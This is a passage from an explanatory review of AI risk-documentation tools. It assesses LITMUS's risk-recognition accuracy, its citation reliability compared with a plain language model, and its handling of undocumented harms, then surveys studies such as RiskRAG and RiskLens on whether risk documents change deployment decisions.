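The evidence in this example is less specific than the verdict suggests. Of the 14 pages LITMUS retrieved, only one has a title about speech recognition. Most of the others concern self-driving vehicles or AI bias in general, and one is the 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues, so LITMUS used a general list of risks as evidence that a general risk applied. Another sample card lists toxic content as a risk, with a probability of 0.98, for software that helps companies run fleets of vehicles. The evidence is that AI training data from public websites often contain toxic text, but the description mentions only large datasets, not websites.

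The cards also lack much of what Derczynski and colleagues wanted on a risk card. LITMUS doesn't estimate how likely or severe a harm is, or distinguish between the people it could affect.

### How well LITMUS recognises risks

Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of a use and a risk. For 200 pairs, a language model rewrote real incidents as descriptions of planned systems, leaving out the company and what had gone wrong. For the other 120, ChatGPT invented uses to which a given risk supposedly does not apply, such as an offline spell-checker for the risk of environmental harm. The team worded each claim as both "is a risk" and "is not a risk". They also gave the same pairs to GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, without LITMUS's search.

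| Wording | System | Real risks found (of 200) | Irrelevant risks flagged (of 120) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is a risk" | LITMUS | 196 | 33 | 88% |
| "Is a risk" | Language model alone | 199 | 32 | 90% |
| "Is not a risk" | LITMUS | 177 | 11 | 89% |
| "Is not a risk" | Language model alone | 200 | 55 | 83% |

The accuracy figures here come from the published counts. The 94% that the paper prints for LITMUS with the negative wording is its precision (the share of flagged risks that were real), not its accuracy.

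With the positive wording, the two systems perform about equally well, and both flag more than a quarter of the irrelevant risks. With the negative wording, LITMUS raises far fewer false alarms than the language model but misses 23 real risks. Between the positive and negative wordings, LITMUS's false alarms fall by 22 and its missed risks rise by 19, so at least 41 of its verdicts change. By the same calculation, at least 24 of the language model's verdicts change. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS isn't sensitive to the wording, which fits its overall accuracy, since that stays almost the same, but not its individual verdicts. An assessor who relies on LITMUS for one product should therefore try both wordings.

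The test pairs also have weaknesses. One of the supposedly irrelevant risks is unfair discrimination by software that uses only payment records to decide who gets credit. Many auditors would consider that risk relevant, since income and spending differ between social groups, so some of the 33 false alarms may be correct warnings. The incident pairs may also be too easy, because a search could find online news reports of the incidents, but no such reports exist for a new product.

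LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources. When the researchers checked 75 citations from the language model, only 14 were fully correct, and two thirds had titles that matched no real publication. LITMUS links to pages it has retrieved, so readers can check whether they support the claim.

However, readers may disagree about what they find there. Three experts each examined 50 of LITMUS's smaller claims, along with the evidence for each and the program's label for it. On average, pairs of experts gave the same answer 72% of the time. They agreed 87% of the time on whether the claim fitted the described use, but only 62% on whether LITMUS had correctly labelled the evidence as supporting or contradicting it. On that last question, all three agreed in 22 of the 50 cases. LITMUS matched the majority in 86% of the cases that had a majority, but the split was often two to one.

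### When nobody has written about a harm

LITMUS missed a real risk in the case of Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying division after predicting prices badly. The rewritten description was of a model that forecasts house prices to help people make informed decisions, and the risk was a lack of capability or robustness. LITMUS found research in which models had predicted house prices accurately, and classified the risk as contradicted by the evidence. But a model that does well in a study can still lose money for a company that uses it to buy thousands of homes. The rewritten description omitted that Zillow used the predictions to buy homes, so nothing in it directed LITMUS to look for evidence about that use.

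In that case LITMUS at least found relevant research. The fact-checking method behind it can also return "undecided" when there isn't enough evidence either way, but LITMUS counts an undecided claim as unsupported. If most of the smaller claims are undecided, the final verdict is "contradicting". A developer will probably think this means someone has looked for the harm and not found it.

This rule works against harms specific to one application. For the company that makes synthetic voices for people who can no longer speak, a search for discrimination by AI would find plenty of pages, but a search for synthetic voices that mispronounce the Welsh names in a customer's family might find none. LITMUS would then support the general risk and reject the one the company could fix. Harms that people have only imagined, for instance with AHA!, have the same problem until someone studies them.

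Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They recommend reading such results as gaps in the evidence, and using LITMUS alongside experts who can anticipate new harms. By the program's rule, a harm that nobody has written about should fail with both wordings, because there is no evidence that it is or isn't a risk. LITMUS could also make such results clearer by running both wordings and reporting "no evidence found" whenever both fail.

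### Whether risk documents change decisions

There is very little evidence that any of these documents has changed a design or stopped a deployment. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 such tools, including checklists and documentation templates. Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of whether people found a tool easy to use, and few covered whether it changed how anyone developed AI.

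Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built RiskRAG, software that drafts a risk report for a model from the model cards of similar models and from past incidents. They asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. Participants then read about a relevant incident, along with either a RiskRAG report or the risk sections of the original model cards, and could change their choice. Each participant did this once with each kind of document.

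Among developers, 82% changed their choice after reading the RiskRAG report and 76% after reading the original cards. Among designers, 70% and 62% did. These differences amount to two or three people in each group and could easily be chance, and media professionals showed no such increase. The number of people who changed their minds with either document is more striking, but they had also just read about an incident, such as software that labelled a Black couple as gorillas. No group read about the incident alone, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the documents.

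Participants who changed their minds didn't necessarily make a better choice, because the team had deliberately chosen models of similar quality. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading, which may be a good sign if they had been overconfident. Developers who read the RiskRAG report named more risks and more ways to reduce them when they explained their choice. But the choice was hypothetical, so participants didn't face its consequences.

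In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested software that matches a planned product with similar past incidents. The 21 participants, all familiar with AI, considered a broader range of risks and used incidents to justify their judgements. They also asked for details the software had left out, such as a product's existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues did not study whether anyone changed a product as a result.

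The only description of how a risk document is used in a real decision comes from two staff members in the Dutch city, who told de Troya and colleagues that the aldermen rely on the results of risk assessments when they approve or reject an algorithm before the city uses it. An unfavourable assessment could therefore stop a system, although the study gives no example. Any aldermen who read the welfare tool's assessment would have found no error rate in it.

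Filling in a form may still have effects that the form doesn't record. De Troya and colleagues cite research suggesting that public registers make organisations take stock of their algorithms and the risks. A manager who notices a problem while writing an entry might fix it without mentioning it in the published version.

Better records could show whether this happens. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies keep every version of an entry and give a reason whenever they reclassify a use. Agencies could also report each year what they changed because of the assessment. If Veterans Affairs wrote that it had stopped using race in its care score, a researcher could check the claim against the 2024 entry.
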